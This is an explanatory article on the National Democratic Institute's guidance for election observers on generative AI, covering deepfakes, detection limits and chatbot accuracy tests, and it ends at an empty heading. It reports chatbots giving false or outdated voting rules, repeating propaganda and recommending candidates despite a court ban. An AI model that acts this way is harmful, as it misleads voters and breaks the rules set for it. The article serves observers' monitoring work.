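# The National Democratic Institute on generative AI in elections

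## What is NDI, and what has it published on generative AI and elections?

The National Democratic Institute (NDI) is an American nonprofit, based in Washington, that supports political parties, civic groups and election observers in other countries. It runs no programs in the United States. NDI dates from 1983, the year Congress set up the National Endowment for Democracy (NED), a private foundation that spends public money on democracy work abroad. NED makes some grants directly and passes other money to four "core institutes": NDI, the International Republican Institute (IRI), the Center for International Private Enterprise and the Solidarity Center. NDI is officially nonpartisan and takes no position on American elections, though it is loosely affiliated with the Democratic Party. The US government has been its main funder for most of its history.

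The National Democratic Institute (NDI) has published three texts on generative AI, which produces new text, images, audio or video from patterns in its training data. The first, a position statement from March 2024, concerns democracy in general. The second, a primer from later that year, deals with elections. *Synthetic Voices, Real Voters*, published in January 2026, is a guide of more than forty pages for citizen election observers.

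Citizen election observers are nonpartisan groups that monitor elections in their own country, unlike international missions, which visit for a vote. Many follow the campaign for months, and some independently verify the official results. NDI thinks these groups are better placed than foreign missions to study AI, because they understand local online slang and viral trends and are still there between elections. Their job is to judge how a digital trend affects the election as a whole, rather than to fact-check. One institution they watch is the election management body, the public authority (often an electoral commission) that plans and runs the vote and tells citizens how to take part.

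AI was part of elections well before ChatGPT. Campaigns had chatbots that followed pre-programmed rules. Media monitors used software that sorts posts by sentiment. Election offices scanned ballots with optical mark recognition, which detects a filled bubble on a form. In the guide NDI groups these as tools for processing information that already exists, whereas a generative model makes something new, usually inside a proprietary system that outsiders cannot inspect. The practical difference for an observer is large. Anyone can compare a scanner's reading with the paper ballot, but a chatbot's answer often has no single document behind it. (NDI's boundary is slightly untidy. It defines AI as machine learning and then counts rule-based chatbots, which learn nothing, as AI.)

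The chatbots that now concern NDI answer questions in conversation. They run on large language models, which are systems that have learned to produce text by training on vast amounts of it.

### The statement and the primer

The National Democratic Institute (NDI, 2024) published *Democracy in the Age of GenerativeAI* on March 14, 2024. The copy on NDI's current website no longer shows a date, so it is easy to confuse with a white paper that the International Republican Institute (IRI, 2024) published that August under nearly the same title. They are separate works, although NDI took part in the IRI working group behind the white paper.

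The first concern NDI lists is the digital divide. Billions of people have no internet access, and many places where NDI works lack the electrical power that large AI systems need, so the technology could widen existing gaps. Authoritarian governments may use AI for surveillance and repression. AI-generated content is already eroding trust in sources of information, which NDI calls the most visible concern. NDI considers the concentration of power the deepest concern, because too few individuals, companies and governments can train and deploy these systems, and the people they will affect most have little say.

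But NDI also hopes that generative AI might improve public services, help investigators trace illicit money, let civic groups with few staff reach more people, and bring people with disabilities further into civic life. It credits the technology with predicting climate disasters, which is odd because forecasting is the kind of data analysis that the same text contrasts with generative AI. The statement is best read as a declaration of attitude. NDI commits itself to a "Do No Harm" approach and to attention to local context, but it gives no cases or data and mentions elections only once, as an example of a critical democratic moment.

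NDI's primer, *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Electoral Integrity*, is more useful. It has no printed date, but NDI links in it to the March statement and writes about the crowded election calendar of 2024 as current, so it dates from later that year. NDI argues that many countries happened to vote in the same year that generative tools reached the public, which made "AI in elections" look like one broad threat when the actual uses were varied and still limited. A commission buying software, a party making a video and a voter asking a chatbot for the registration deadline involve different people, harms and remedies. Observers can apply standards they already have if they separate these cases, but will mostly feel overwhelmed if they treat them as one problem.

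NDI concludes from this that generative AI can increase the scale of false election information and make its source harder to find, but does not fundamentally change the threat. That is a reasonable guide to method but an incomplete account of the risk. Several of the separate problems have a common cause in the small number of companies whose closed models underlie them, which was the central point of NDI's March statement. NDI does note in the primer that technology companies largely set the rules in line with their own interests, but under a division by use, no observer has the task of watching the companies themselves.

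NDI also mistakenly says in a footnote to the primer that large language models retrieve existing content from their dataset. The models actually generate text from learned patterns, so they can give a wrong polling date even when every source they learned from had the right one. The 2026 guide describes them correctly.

AI got less attention at NDI's public events that year. The National Democratic Institute (2024) published a recap of "Safeguarding Global Elections in 2024", a discussion it held with the magazine *Foreign Policy* before Mexico's presidential election. The speakers included Julia Brothers, NDI's senior advisor for elections, who later wrote the guide. She said AI and social media can mislead voters and damage confidence in an election, but can also carry useful voting information to people where they already are. Most of the discussion covered other topics, such as independent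 commissions, the safety of observers in Mexico and whether losing candidates accept results.

### The funding collapse of 2025

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a halt to US foreign assistance. The endowment said the order did not cover most of its money, but it lost access to its Treasury accounts anyway. In February, NPR's *Trump funding freeze halts decades of U.S. democracy work around the world* (2025) reported that NDI and IRI had furloughed two-thirds of their Washington staff and were closing offices overseas.

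Tamara Cofman Wittes, NDI's president since March 2024, gave Congress a fuller count of the losses in spring 2025. Hill Heat's *House Appropriations Committee* (2025) lists her as a witness for April 2. According to an opinion piece by the journalist Linda Robinson, The Hill's *National Endowment for Democracy cuts are penny-wise, pound-foolish*, Wittes testified that 93 of NDI's 97 awards had ended, three-quarters of its offices had closed and about 1,000 people had lost their jobs. IRI's president described losses just as severe, with 92 of 95 programs halted and all 64 foreign offices shut, so NDI's Democratic ties do not seem to explain the cuts. The Global Democracy Coalition's *When Aid Fades* (2025) reports more than 1,600 terminated US grants across the field, almost 70% of the government's awards for democracy and related work.

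The endowment regained part of its funds in March 2025, and in August it won a preliminary injunction that bars the government from withholding its appropriation, according to its law firm's announcement, *Preliminary Injunction Prohibits Federal Government from Withholding Funding* (Munger, Tolles & Olson, 2025). At the end of the year, Wittes wrote in *NDI President Tamara Wittes’ Message of Hope for 2026* that NDI had "emerged from this crisis" and was working on every continent again. She gave no figures for staff or offices, so it is hard to tell how much of the old organization has returned.

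NDI's future funding depends mostly on Congress. Damon Wilson, president of the National Endowment for Democracy, told a House committee in May 2026 that the endowment supplies on average 81% of the core institutes' funding (*The National Endowment for Democracy*, 2026). NDI's own share may be higher or lower. The administration's budget request for fiscal 2027 would eliminate the endowment's funding, according to the trade site Legis1. In February, members of both parties on the House panel that handles this money defended the endowment, as Bloomberg Government's *Spending Panel Defends International Aid Agency Targeted by GOP* (2026) reported. Negotiations were still unfinished in early December 2026, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, and the stopgap law that funds the government was due to expire on December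 11.

### Is NDI a neutral party?

NDI's dependence on one government is also the oldest complaint against it. Richard Falk, a former United Nations special rapporteur, has called NDI and IRI "overtly ideological" in their makeup and funding. Critics can point, for example, to Chile, where NDI worked with opposition leaders before the 1988 plebiscite on military rule and took part in a US-funded effort on the "No" side. Russia declared NDI an "undesirable organization" in 2016, Cambodia expelled it in 2017, and China announced sanctions on it and its then president, Derek Mitchell, in 2020. Criticism also comes from Washington, where the Center for Renewing America, a conservative think tank, calls the endowment a "partisan political weapon", according to NPR.

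NDI replied to the Chinese sanctions that it supports democratic principles "transparently and legally" and would continue to do so. Wilson defends the endowment and its institutes at greater length. He says Congress made the endowment a private foundation because civic groups often cannot safely or credibly work with a foreign government, and that it backs local people who act on their own terms. But he concedes a fair part of the objection in the same testimony when he describes a mandate to advance US interests.

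The bans are weak evidence that NDI is biased, because the governments of Russia, China and Cambodia allow little real electoral competition and have their own reasons to keep out anyone who trains election monitors. NDI's funding is a better argument for bias, and how much it matters depends on what NDI is offering. American funding doesn't make a procedure for testing a chatbot less sound, since anyone can repeat the test. But a local observer group depends on its reputation for impartiality, and a hostile politician could use a link with NDI against it, however good the method is.

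### How NDI made the 2026 guide

The Swedish International Development Cooperation Agency (Sida) funded *Synthetic Voices, Real Voters* as part of a project on digital threats to elections. The National Democratic Institute's *Citizen Observers Counter Emerging Digital Threats in Elections* describes a year of online exchanges and in-person workshops with citizen observers, privacy and civic technology groups, and academics. The discussions covered both AI and the use of personal data in campaigns, and led to a second guidebook on personal data. Representatives of 26 countries contributed across the two topics.

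An advisory group supported NDI's work on AI. NDI names ten members, including people from Yiaga Africa in Nigeria, Civil Network OPORA in Ukraine, the Legal Network for Truthful Elections in the Philippines and the research group AI Forensics. None represents an AI company or an election management body. In August 2025, NDI presented the outline and guidance in Nairobi to experts and to representatives of the Global Network of Domestic Election Monitors, whose members had asked for help on the subject. Brothers wrote the text with support from two others. The guide is written by observers for observers, and it emphasizes cheap methods that need no field deployment, which suits a period when, as NDI notes, funding for citizen observation is shrinking worldwide.

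NDI's tone is calmer in the guide than in its March 2024 statement. It tells observers to gather evidence and "not assume the worst", and it judges that generative AI's effect on elections had so far been somewhat limited, with no systematic operation that changed an outcome. NDI has become less hopeful about regulation. In 2024 it was heartened by how quickly governments were acting, but in the guide it calls the rules nascent in most regions and says technology companies have had only limited constructive engagement with election experts.

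NDI bases its definition of harm on existing human rights law. In General Comment 25, the UN Human Rights Committee holds that voters should be able to form opinions free of "manipulative interference". NDI also infers from the right to stand for office without discrimination that governments have a duty to keep the contest between candidates fair. Both principles have to be balanced against freedom of expression, which rules out treating every piece of AI-made campaign material as an offense.

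The guide keeps the primer's division into three uses of AI, with some changes. The primer's category of election administration had included observers' own use of AI, which the guide leaves out. Each of the three now comes with its own risks and with a kind of monitoring that many groups already do:

- Synthetic political content, such as deepfakes (realistic AI-made media of things that never happened), can mislead voters and put some candidates at an unfair disadvantage. Observers can study it as part of social media monitoring.
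- Chatbots as a source of voter information may give false or inconsistent answers about how to vote or who won. This fits within the monitoring of voter education.
- AI in election administration can damage trust if an election office buys or secures it badly. Groups that already monitor election technology can add it to their work.

NDI admits that the categories overlap, since a chatbot can write propaganda and an election office can run a chatbot. It keeps them separate because they require different methods. Researchers can collect social media posts or put test questions to a chatbot, but neither method shows what software an election commission has bought.

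Few groups have the resources to cover all three, and NDI does not ask them to. It suggests that each group first find out how people in its country get political news, how many use chatbots and whether they trust the answers, and how the election office has handled new technology before. The group then plots each risk by likelihood and impact, meaning the number of voters affected or the influence on the result, and puts most of its effort where both are high. The answers will differ by country, but NDI found little use of generative AI in election offices at the time of writing, while parties, their supporters and anonymous accounts were already producing synthetic content.

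## How does NDI say observers should handle deepfakes and other synthetic political content?

In its 2026 guide, NDI divides synthetic political content (media made or altered by machine) into four types. They differ mainly in what the maker wants from the audience.

| Type | Maker's aim | Electoral harm | Other uses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deepfakes | Deception | Confused voters, an unfair contest, lower trust in institutions, and the "liar's dividend" (dismissing real evidence as fake) | Satire |
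| Campaign materials | Persuasion | Poorer political debate, more polarization | Satire, voter outreach and mobilization |
| Fake accounts | Deception | Invented grassroots support ("astroturfing") and a false appearance of consensus | Satire |
| AI "slop" (low-quality content made in bulk) | Attention | Deception, poorer political debate | Spam and marketing |

Most deepfakes in recent elections have tried to discredit a candidate or party. But before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake video showed Catherine Connolly, the candidate who went on to win, announcing that she was leaving the race. NDI treats the video as an attack on participation rather than a smear, because supporters who believed it would have had no reason to vote for her.

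In early 2024, political ads on Facebook in India used realistic but obviously invented images of Prime Minister Narendra Modi as an astronaut and as a soldier. NDI regards such images as free speech and not a problem in themselves, although critics have accused some AI campaign content of fear-mongering or exploiting racist stereotypes. NDI objects that the Indian ads broke Facebook's own rules on generative AI and that Facebook did not enforce those rules.

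Fake accounts defeat several methods that investigators have long relied on. An avatar named "Anita Pettit", presented as an investigative journalist, gained followers and was used to plant news stories across West Africa. Investigators often expose an account like this by finding the source of its profile picture, but an AI-generated face has no original photo to find. The accounts can also behave naturally enough to get past software that looks for automated posting.

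Although slop is often not political, NDI includes it because its volume can crowd out real discussion and because platform algorithms may promote whatever gets attention.

Real cases often fit more than one type. Videos glorifying Ibrahim Traoré, the military ruler of Burkina Faso, show him in combat, announcing trade deals that do not exist and launching construction projects. The videos have features of both deepfakes and propaganda, and influencers have spread them in several languages far beyond the country. In Texas, the National Republican Senatorial Committee published an ad in March 2026 in which an AI version of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, reads out posts from X. Talarico wrote the posts, as PolitiFact noted, but he never made the recording. Observers can handle such cases by recording the type and the intent separately, as NDI advises.

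### Legitimate uses by parties

NDI's 2024 primer says generative AI helps campaigns reach more voters, and reach them in their own language. For example, *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025), a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, cites an assessment that Indian campaigns in 2024 used AI mostly to connect with voters, including by translating material in a country with more than 22 languages. These campaigns also made deepfakes of celebrities and dead politicians.

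Satire is harder to judge because it doesn't always come with a warning. During the 2026 Texas primaries, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported on a YouTube channel that uses AI to portray public figures as children. Its video carried the platform's label for synthetic content. Senator John Cornyn posted a more sophisticated fake that showed a rival, Wesley Hunt, as a "show dog", with no disclosure. NDI wants groups to write down beforehand how they will tell harmless content from misleading content.

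### Shallow fakes, the liar's dividend and attacks on women

Shallow fakes are misleading edits made with ordinary software, such as a cropped photograph or a slowed-down video. NDI thinks the difference between shallow fakes and deepfakes matters less than people assume, because both spread widely and do similar harm. The main difference is that observers need more time to debunk a deepfake and trace its source.

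Some experimental evidence supports this view. In *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*, a report for the civil society alliance CIVICUS, Van Damme (2025) describes a 2024 study by Hameleers in which Dutch participants watched manipulated videos of a conservative politician appearing to give a radical speech against immigration. On average, they found the deepfakes less credible than the shallow fakes. The study covered one topic in one country, and deepfakes have improved since. But Van Damme also finds that shallow fakes dominate in poorer countries, while platforms write their rules on manipulated media mainly for deepfakes. An observer group that counted only AI content could therefore miss most of the deception in an election.

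The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron, who coined the term "liar's dividend" in 2019, argued that the effect grows as the public learns about deepfakes, because a skeptical audience doubts real recordings too. Observers' reports on deepfakes therefore also make it easier to believe someone who falsely calls a real recording fake. An observer group could probably reduce this risk by confirming authentic recordings as prominently as it exposes fakes.

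Deepfakes of women in politics are much more likely to be sexualized or demeaning than those of men. People who want to drive a woman out of public life can now make realistic nude images of her without her consent. NDI suggests that observers give this content its own code or work with women's rights groups that already track it. The technique is secondary here too, and in Namibia, according to Van Damme, the manipulated media that questioned whether Netumbo Nandi-Ndaitwah was fit to be president were shallow fakes.

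### The monitoring method

Once a group has ranked its risks by likelihood and impact, it decides what to watch. NDI advises monitoring more than one of the platforms where voters get their political news, because synthetic content moves between them. The group then lists the accounts to follow and sorts them by type of owner, such as candidates, officials, party supporters, influencers and media. Monitoring ideally starts well before the campaign and continues after election day if anyone disputes the result. A pilot in a quiet period lets the team test its tools and codes.

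Collecting the posts can be difficult. Most groups use their own scraping programs or "social listening" software, which is made for businesses and is getting expensive. TikTok offers few automated options, so many researchers monitor its feeds manually, and private WhatsApp messages are mostly inaccessible. NDI tells groups to state these gaps when they publish. Observers in the field can fill some of them by reporting what circulates locally.

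Observers then code each item for its type, medium, intent and likely electoral harm, and for whether it carried an AI label. The Connolly video, for instance, would be coded as a deceptive deepfake video that could misinform voters. NDI warns against cataloging every meme and treats an item as relevant if it has a plausible link to participation, fairness between candidates, violence or the legitimacy of the result. It advises groups that already monitor social media to add a code for AI to their existing scheme, which saves money and lets them compare AI content with everything else they collect.

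To measure reach, the group counts reactions, shares, comments and followers, and tracks when items appear and how they move between platforms. It also checks whether the items break the law or the platform's rules. These measures show how many people engaged with an item, but not whether anyone changed their mind or their vote, so NDI is too generous in presenting them as a way to understand impact.

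Verification relies mostly on ordinary investigation:

- **Source:** Who posted the item first, and what else does that account post? The accounts behind the Traoré videos are not news organizations that could have had such footage.
- **Context:** Would this person plausibly be in that place, saying those words?
- **Witnesses:** Observers can call the news agency whose logo appears in a clip, compare an official's public calendar with the supposed date of a video, or ask people who were there.

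Visual flaws such as odd hands, mismatched shadows and garbled lettering can still help, but they are becoming rarer.

NDI's model for this work is a study that AI Forensics released in June 2025. The researchers automatically extracted data from TikTok and Instagram in Spain, Germany and Poland, then examined content and accounts qualitatively to learn how AI slop goes viral, how the platforms label it, and how "agentic" accounts use AI to help mass-produce it. They found that the platforms labeled too little AI content and that users could easily overlook the existing labels. NDI gives no percentages, so observers can't tell from its summary how large the gap was or which platform did better.

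### Why NDI distrusts detection software

NDI says observers can use AI detectors, but only alongside other checks. The tools usually give a percentage likelihood that an item is fake, and two tools can contradict each other. Companies that build generators can correct the flaws that detectors look for. Cropping or screenshotting an image may be enough to hide its origin. Detectors can also be less accurate for races or genders that are scarce in their training data, so NDI suggests looking for tools from the region.

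When fakes are rare, even a fairly accurate detector can flag more genuine items than fake ones. In an invented example, a group collects 1,000 items, of which 50 are fake, and its detector is right 90% of the time on both fake and genuine items. It flags 45 of the fakes, but also 95 of the 950 genuine items, so about two-thirds of its 140 flags are wrong. If only 10 of the 1,000 items were fake, the same detector would flag 9 fakes and 99 genuine items. A group that published those flags as findings would mostly be calling genuine content fake, which would help politicians with something to hide. The flags are useful only as a list of items for people to check.

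Large AI companies also try to put invisible watermarks on what their tools produce, but their own detectors sometimes miss them. Content credentials are data that a newsroom or election office attaches to its own genuine material to show where it came from, usually with tools that follow the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A credential helps observers confirm that an item is real, but a missing one doesn't show whether the item is real or fake, since most people don't use the tools.

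### Has AI content changed an election?

The evidence from 2024 mostly supports NDI's judgment that no systematic AI operation had yet changed an outcome. Simon and Altay collected estimates from many countries, and nearly all are low:

- In India, fewer than two dozen of 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages contained AI-generated content.
- In Bangladesh, deepfakes made up 1.9% of the content that fact-checkers examined, by one estimate.
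- In the United States, about 6% of the election misinformation that the News Literacy Project tracked involved AI.
- Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute confirmed only 16 viral cases of AI-enabled disinformation in the British general election.
- Meta reported that AI accounted for less than 1% of fact-checked misinformation on its platforms during the year's elections.

Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election is the hardest case for this view. Two days before the vote, a fake audio clip that seemed to implicate the pro-European candidate in electoral fraud went viral, and the pro-Russian candidate won. Nobody has shown that the clip changed the result. Simon and Altay point instead to distrust of institutions and existing pro-Russian feeling, which could explain both the result and the clip's popularity.

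Besides pointing to rarity, Simon and Altay argue that mass persuasion is difficult with any technology. They cite a meta-analysis of 40 field experiments that put the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections at zero. In another experiment, about 1.7 million persuadable voters each saw an average of 754 political ads over eight months, with minimal effect. They conclude that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects on elections but not subtler ones.

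Van Damme agrees that the feared "deepfake election" did not happen, but she says the early alarm pushed platforms, governments and civic groups to prepare, which may have limited the damage. Simon and Altay think the alarm was a technology panic that can lower trust in democracy. We can't know what would have happened in 2024 without the preparation, but Simon and Altay's explanation fits the evidence better, because ordinary falsehoods were plentiful that year and people who wanted to mislead voters had little need of AI. According to the Atlantic Council (2024), Microsoft's threat analysts reported in August 2024 that many influence operations had gone back to simple manipulation that had worked before.

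The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a global scientific organization, reports a more worrying count. Its *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025) covers 215 incidents in the 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024. Four-fifths of the countries had at least one incident, and 69% of the incidents involved a harmful role, according to an abstract reposted by the blog Hodges' Model (2025). (Van Damme wrongly describes all 215 as deepfake disinformation. IPIE counted every use of generative AI, and she herself reports that 38% of party and candidate incidents were beneficial.) A harmful incident doesn't necessarily change an election's result. But 46% of the incidents had no known source, which is a more serious problem for NDI's judgment because observers can hardly rule out a coordinated operation when they don't know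 who made almost half of the material.

The International Foundation for Electoral Systems (IFES), a nonprofit that works on elections worldwide, argues that the early evidence is no reason to relax. Its *Brave New Ballot* gives two reasons: the amount of synthetic content will probably grow soon, and its misuse can damage democracy without changing who wins. NDI would accept the second, since most of the harms in its own table concern trust and debate. The predicted growth occurred in the United States within months of the guide's publication.

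### The 2026 US midterms

Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the November 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, according to a Nieman Lab article citing Poynter (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Groups affiliated with the Republican Party ran 90% of the ads.

Most of the growth came late in the cycle. *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), by the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, reported only $19.7 million in spending on AI-made ads by late May. By October 11, the group had counted 220 videos and more than $137 million in spending, compared with less than $50,000 in 2024, according to Rogelberg's Fortune article *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026).

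More than 70% of those 220 videos did not disclose the use of AI. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame a patchwork of state laws. The true share of AI ads without disclosure is probably higher. The researchers find some AI ads by searching for disclaimers and others through news reports or their own viewing, so they are most likely to miss unlabeled ads with subtle AI work (Wesleyan Media Project, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026).

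These figures measure prevalence, not persuasion. The $187 million is what campaigns paid to show the ads, and the Wesleyan count includes any video made even partly with AI. That can mean anything from a generated handshake in place of stock footage to an ad by Ken Paxton, Talarico's Republican opponent, in which a fake Talarico writes in a Bible with a crayon and delivers an invented monologue on God and gender. Political strategists say AI videos can be persuasive as well as quick and cheap, according to The Express Tribune (2026), but this is opinion rather than measurement, and strategists make a living from persuasion. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that voters may absorb false claims even from ads they recognize as AI, or may stop believing anything. His prediction is plausible, but to show an effect, researchers would need to compare voters who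 saw an AI ad with similar voters who did not.

The midterms weaken one argument for calm. Simon and Altay reasoned that AI could have had only limited effects in 2024 because campaigns rarely used it to persuade voters, but such use is no longer rare in the United States. There is still evidence that political ads change few votes, however they are made. NDI's judgment about outcomes therefore still looks right, but it has less support than it did in January.

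Campaign chatbots may matter more than the ads. In *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, written for the Brennan Center for Justice, Bayar (2026) warns that chatbots could give voters false information or make promises the campaign does not endorse. The research on persuasion is also less reassuring about chatbots than about the ads. Simon and Altay cite experiments in which talking with a language model reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories and their worries about a vaccine. However, the participants were paid, and campaigns may struggle to get ordinary voters to talk to a bot for long.

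NDI's method for synthetic content would miss most of this, because private conversations leave no public posts to code or shares to count. Observers would have to question the campaign's bot themselves, much as NDI tells them to do with general-purpose chatbots.

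## How does NDI say AI should be checked when voters or election officials rely on it?

Observers check a chatbot by asking it the questions a voter would ask and comparing its answers with the official rules. They rely mainly on interviews and public records to check an election office's use of AI.

The National Democratic Institute gives several reasons to be wary of chatbots. A model can reproduce bias or falsehoods in its training data, and outsiders can deliberately flood the web with propaganda for models to absorb. Models also "hallucinate", inventing answers and presenting them as fact, and can be less reliable in languages other than English. A chatbot's owner, or a government with power over the owner, can build its politics into the system. NDI cites chatbots that repeated government propaganda instead of answering, and hateful rants that followed a politically motivated adjustment.

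The size of the risk depends on how many voters ask AI about elections. CSIS's *Will LLMs Help or Hinder the Democratic Process?* cites a survey in which only 9% of respondents planned to use language models to research the US midterms. In a Dutch survey, about one in ten people were likely to ask a chatbot for election advice. But people also see AI answers without looking for them. *AI and Elections* (2026), by the US nonprofit States United, cites Pew figures showing that about 60% of American adults say they read the AI summaries above search results.

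### Does 85% accuracy mean 15% misinformation?

NDI argues in its 2024 primer that a model with 85% accuracy on civic information is "actively misinforming voters 15% of the time". If errors were independent, a voter who asked five questions would have a 56% chance of getting at least one wrong answer, since the chance of five correct answers would be 0.85^5, or about 44%. Errors are probably not independent, because one voter's questions tend to concern the same place and the same few rules. Wrong answers would then be concentrated among fewer voters, and more than 44% of voters would get five correct answers.

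A bigger problem is that NDI treats every answer that isn't accurate as misinformation. A chatbot that refuses to answer and sends the voter to the electoral commission lowers its accuracy score without misleading anyone. A partly correct answer may be harmless or may cause someone to lose their vote, depending on what is missing.

NDI also compares the chatbot with a perfect source. Without a chatbot, a voter might ask a relative, scroll through social media or read an official page that nobody has updated. A chatbot that is right 85% of the time is better than a source that is right 70% of the time, but worse than a good telephone helpline. The chatbot studies below don't test those other sources on the same questions, so they can't show whether chatbots leave voters worse informed overall. NDI is still right that a high accuracy score is no reason to relax, since a small error rate can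 affect many people when a chatbot has millions of users.

### The test procedure

NDI suggests testing several of the chatbots that people in the country use with a standard list of questions. Some cover the basics, such as who can vote, when, and with what documents. Others are about the candidates' positions, the credibility of past elections, or the rights of voters and observers. NDI also suggests asking the chatbots outright whom to vote for.

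The group asks every chatbot the same questions in every language, and keeps them in the same order because a chatbot draws on earlier parts of a conversation. It runs the tests as close together as it can, since companies update their models often and an update made between tests a few weeks apart could look like a difference between products. It records the date, time, language and model version, and archives each answer word for word because a later version may answer differently.

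The group decides how to code answers before the test, after a pilot if necessary. NDI wants several levels of accuracy (false, incomplete, partially correct and correct), which is more careful than the arithmetic in its primer. Observers also code political bias, refusals, any official source the chatbot recommends, the references it cites, and whether the answer fits the company's election policy. They shouldn't count it as a failure when a chatbot can't name polling stations that the election office hasn't announced yet.

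A group could test every three months during the nine months before the vote. NDI also recommends testing after election day, when voters may ask whether the result is sound and how complaints work. Some questions have to change over time, so a group that wants to measure a trend needs to keep a core set the same.

NDI doesn't tell observers to ask each question several times within a round, though this would take little extra work. A chatbot can give two different answers to the same question a minute apart, so with only one answer per question, a small difference between two chatbots or two languages may be due to chance.

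### The Sri Lankan model case

NDI's example of such a test is Democracy Reporting International's *Biased by Design?*, a study of Sri Lanka's 2025 local elections. Between April 4 and 7, researchers asked ChatGPT 4.0, Gemini, Copilot and DeepSeek 18 questions in English, Tamil and Sinhala.

Sixteen questions were about the electoral process. The researchers gave a refusal 0, a false or misleading answer 1, a partially correct answer 2 and a correct answer 3. The other two questions asked which party to support, one for a voter worried about workers' rights and one for a voter worried about the rights of sexual minorities. On these, the researchers gave a refusal 0, a biased answer 1 and an unbiased answer 2.

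| Language | Correct | Partially correct | False or misleading | Refused | Biased political answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sinhala | 46 of 64 (71.9%) | 7 (10.9%) | 11 (17.2%) | 0 | 1 of 8 |
| English | 44 of 64 (68.8%) | 4 (6.2%) | 14 (21.9%) | 2 (3.1%) | 4 of 8 |
| Tamil | 41 of 64 (64.1%) | 9 (14.1%) | 14 (21.9%) | 0 | 3 of 8 |

About one in five answers on the electoral process was false or misleading. NDI and Democracy Reporting International both emphasize that Tamil and English speakers fared worse than Sinhala speakers, but the difference in false answers is only three out of 64, and the bias figures are based on only eight answers per language. The results also don't fit the general rule that chatbots do best in English. The difference between chatbots is more convincing, with 17 false or misleading answers out of 48 from DeepSeek and five from Gemini.

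Observers can learn more from the kinds of mistakes than from the totals. The chatbots explained the electoral system well but failed on current details. When asked for the main candidates, they gave names from earlier elections. The Election Commission's website had no current list at the time. In Tamil, all four chatbots told voters that they could register at regional offices, which wasn't possible for this election. The researchers coded those answers as partially correct, although they could send a voter on a wasted trip.

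Groups that copy the scoring scale could get misleading results if they average the scores. Democracy Reporting International says refusing to answer is often the safest response, but the scale gives refusals the lowest score. On average scores, a chatbot that invented a polling date would rank above one that declined to answer. The researchers avoided this problem by reporting the share of answers in each category.

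### How accurate are chatbots in 2026?

Newer models still make mistakes about elections, mainly when the rules are complicated or have recently changed. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, tested the default free models of six companies in June 2026 with 15 practical questions for each of ten US states, in English and in Spanish. The researchers rated 71% of the English answers and 55% of the Spanish answers accurate and complete. They rated 12% of the English answers and 18% of the Spanish answers outdated or wrong, or about 15% overall, which happens to match the figure in NDI's primer.

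The study also shows that subtracting the accuracy rate from 100% can overstate how often AI misinforms voters. Of the English answers, 29% were not accurate, including 12% that were outdated or wrong. Most of the others in that 29% were incomplete, and some of those left out a step or deadline that could cause a voter to lose their vote. The share of harmful answers is therefore between 12% and 29%.

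The models varied widely. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time in English and 82% in Spanish, while Meta's Muse Spark did so 61% and 38% of the time. The comparison is rough because the researchers questioned Meta's chatbot by hand and the other five through developer interfaces. De la Fuente and colleagues chose states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or past controversies, so these rates are not a national average. Several of the companies have released newer models since June.

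Asking a second chatbot may not help, because different models often make the same mistake. Each of the six models said, in at least one language, that a missing or incorrect date on the envelope could by itself invalidate a Pennsylvania mail ballot, although a court had ruled otherwise in 2025.

The wording of a question also affects the answer. In Utah, voters are supposed to write four identification digits on a mail ballot, but officials can fall back on the signature if the digits are missing. When the researchers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the fallback. Of 36 answers to broader questions about voting by mail, nine mentioned the digits, and only four of those explained the fallback. Observers who ask only narrow questions would therefore judge the AI too favorably.

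de la Fuente and colleagues found less support for NDI's worry about propaganda. They also asked leading questions built on false or misleading election claims, and the models rejected the claims in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones. But many of these claims were well known and journalists had already debunked them. Five of the six models failed to reject a vaguer claim about "ballot harvesting", the collection of other people's ballots, in North Carolina. A new local rumor could be harder still.

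NDI's advice to record references proved useful mainly for identifying answers that had none. Only a third of those answers were complete, and in Spanish fewer than one in ten were. Among answers that did cite sources, those with more citations weren't better. The two most accurate models were GPT-5.5, which cited the fewest sources of any model, and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which cited the most.

States United reports much better results for ChatGPT and Google's AI search feature. In autumn 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's contained a factual error. In January and February 2026, the researchers found no errors in 402 responses. Part of the improvement may be due to changes in the test, which covered six states in the first round but only three in the second. During the second round, Google also began to return bare lists of links, which leave little room for factual errors.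 At least 79 of the 402 responses were such lists.

The two studies are compatible because States United asked routine questions and checked whether each stated fact was true, while more than half of the practical questions in the other study concerned a state's peculiar or changing rules. Even without factual errors, ChatGPT mentioned the state's election website in only 39% of its answers and left declared candidates for governor off 89% of its lists.

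The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that four chatbots failed on 90% of election answers in a study by Forum AI. An answer could fail for inaccuracy, bias or poor choice of sources, so the 90% figure doesn't measure inaccuracy alone.

Questions about whom to vote for are also worth including in these checks. Brazil's electoral court banned chatbots from ranking or recommending candidates in the 2026 election, even when a user asks. Citizen Digital's *Chatbots at the ballot box* reports that when the news agency AFP asked ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini for the best candidates weeks later, all three named some. An observer group could run the same check in minutes.

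### What to ask an election office

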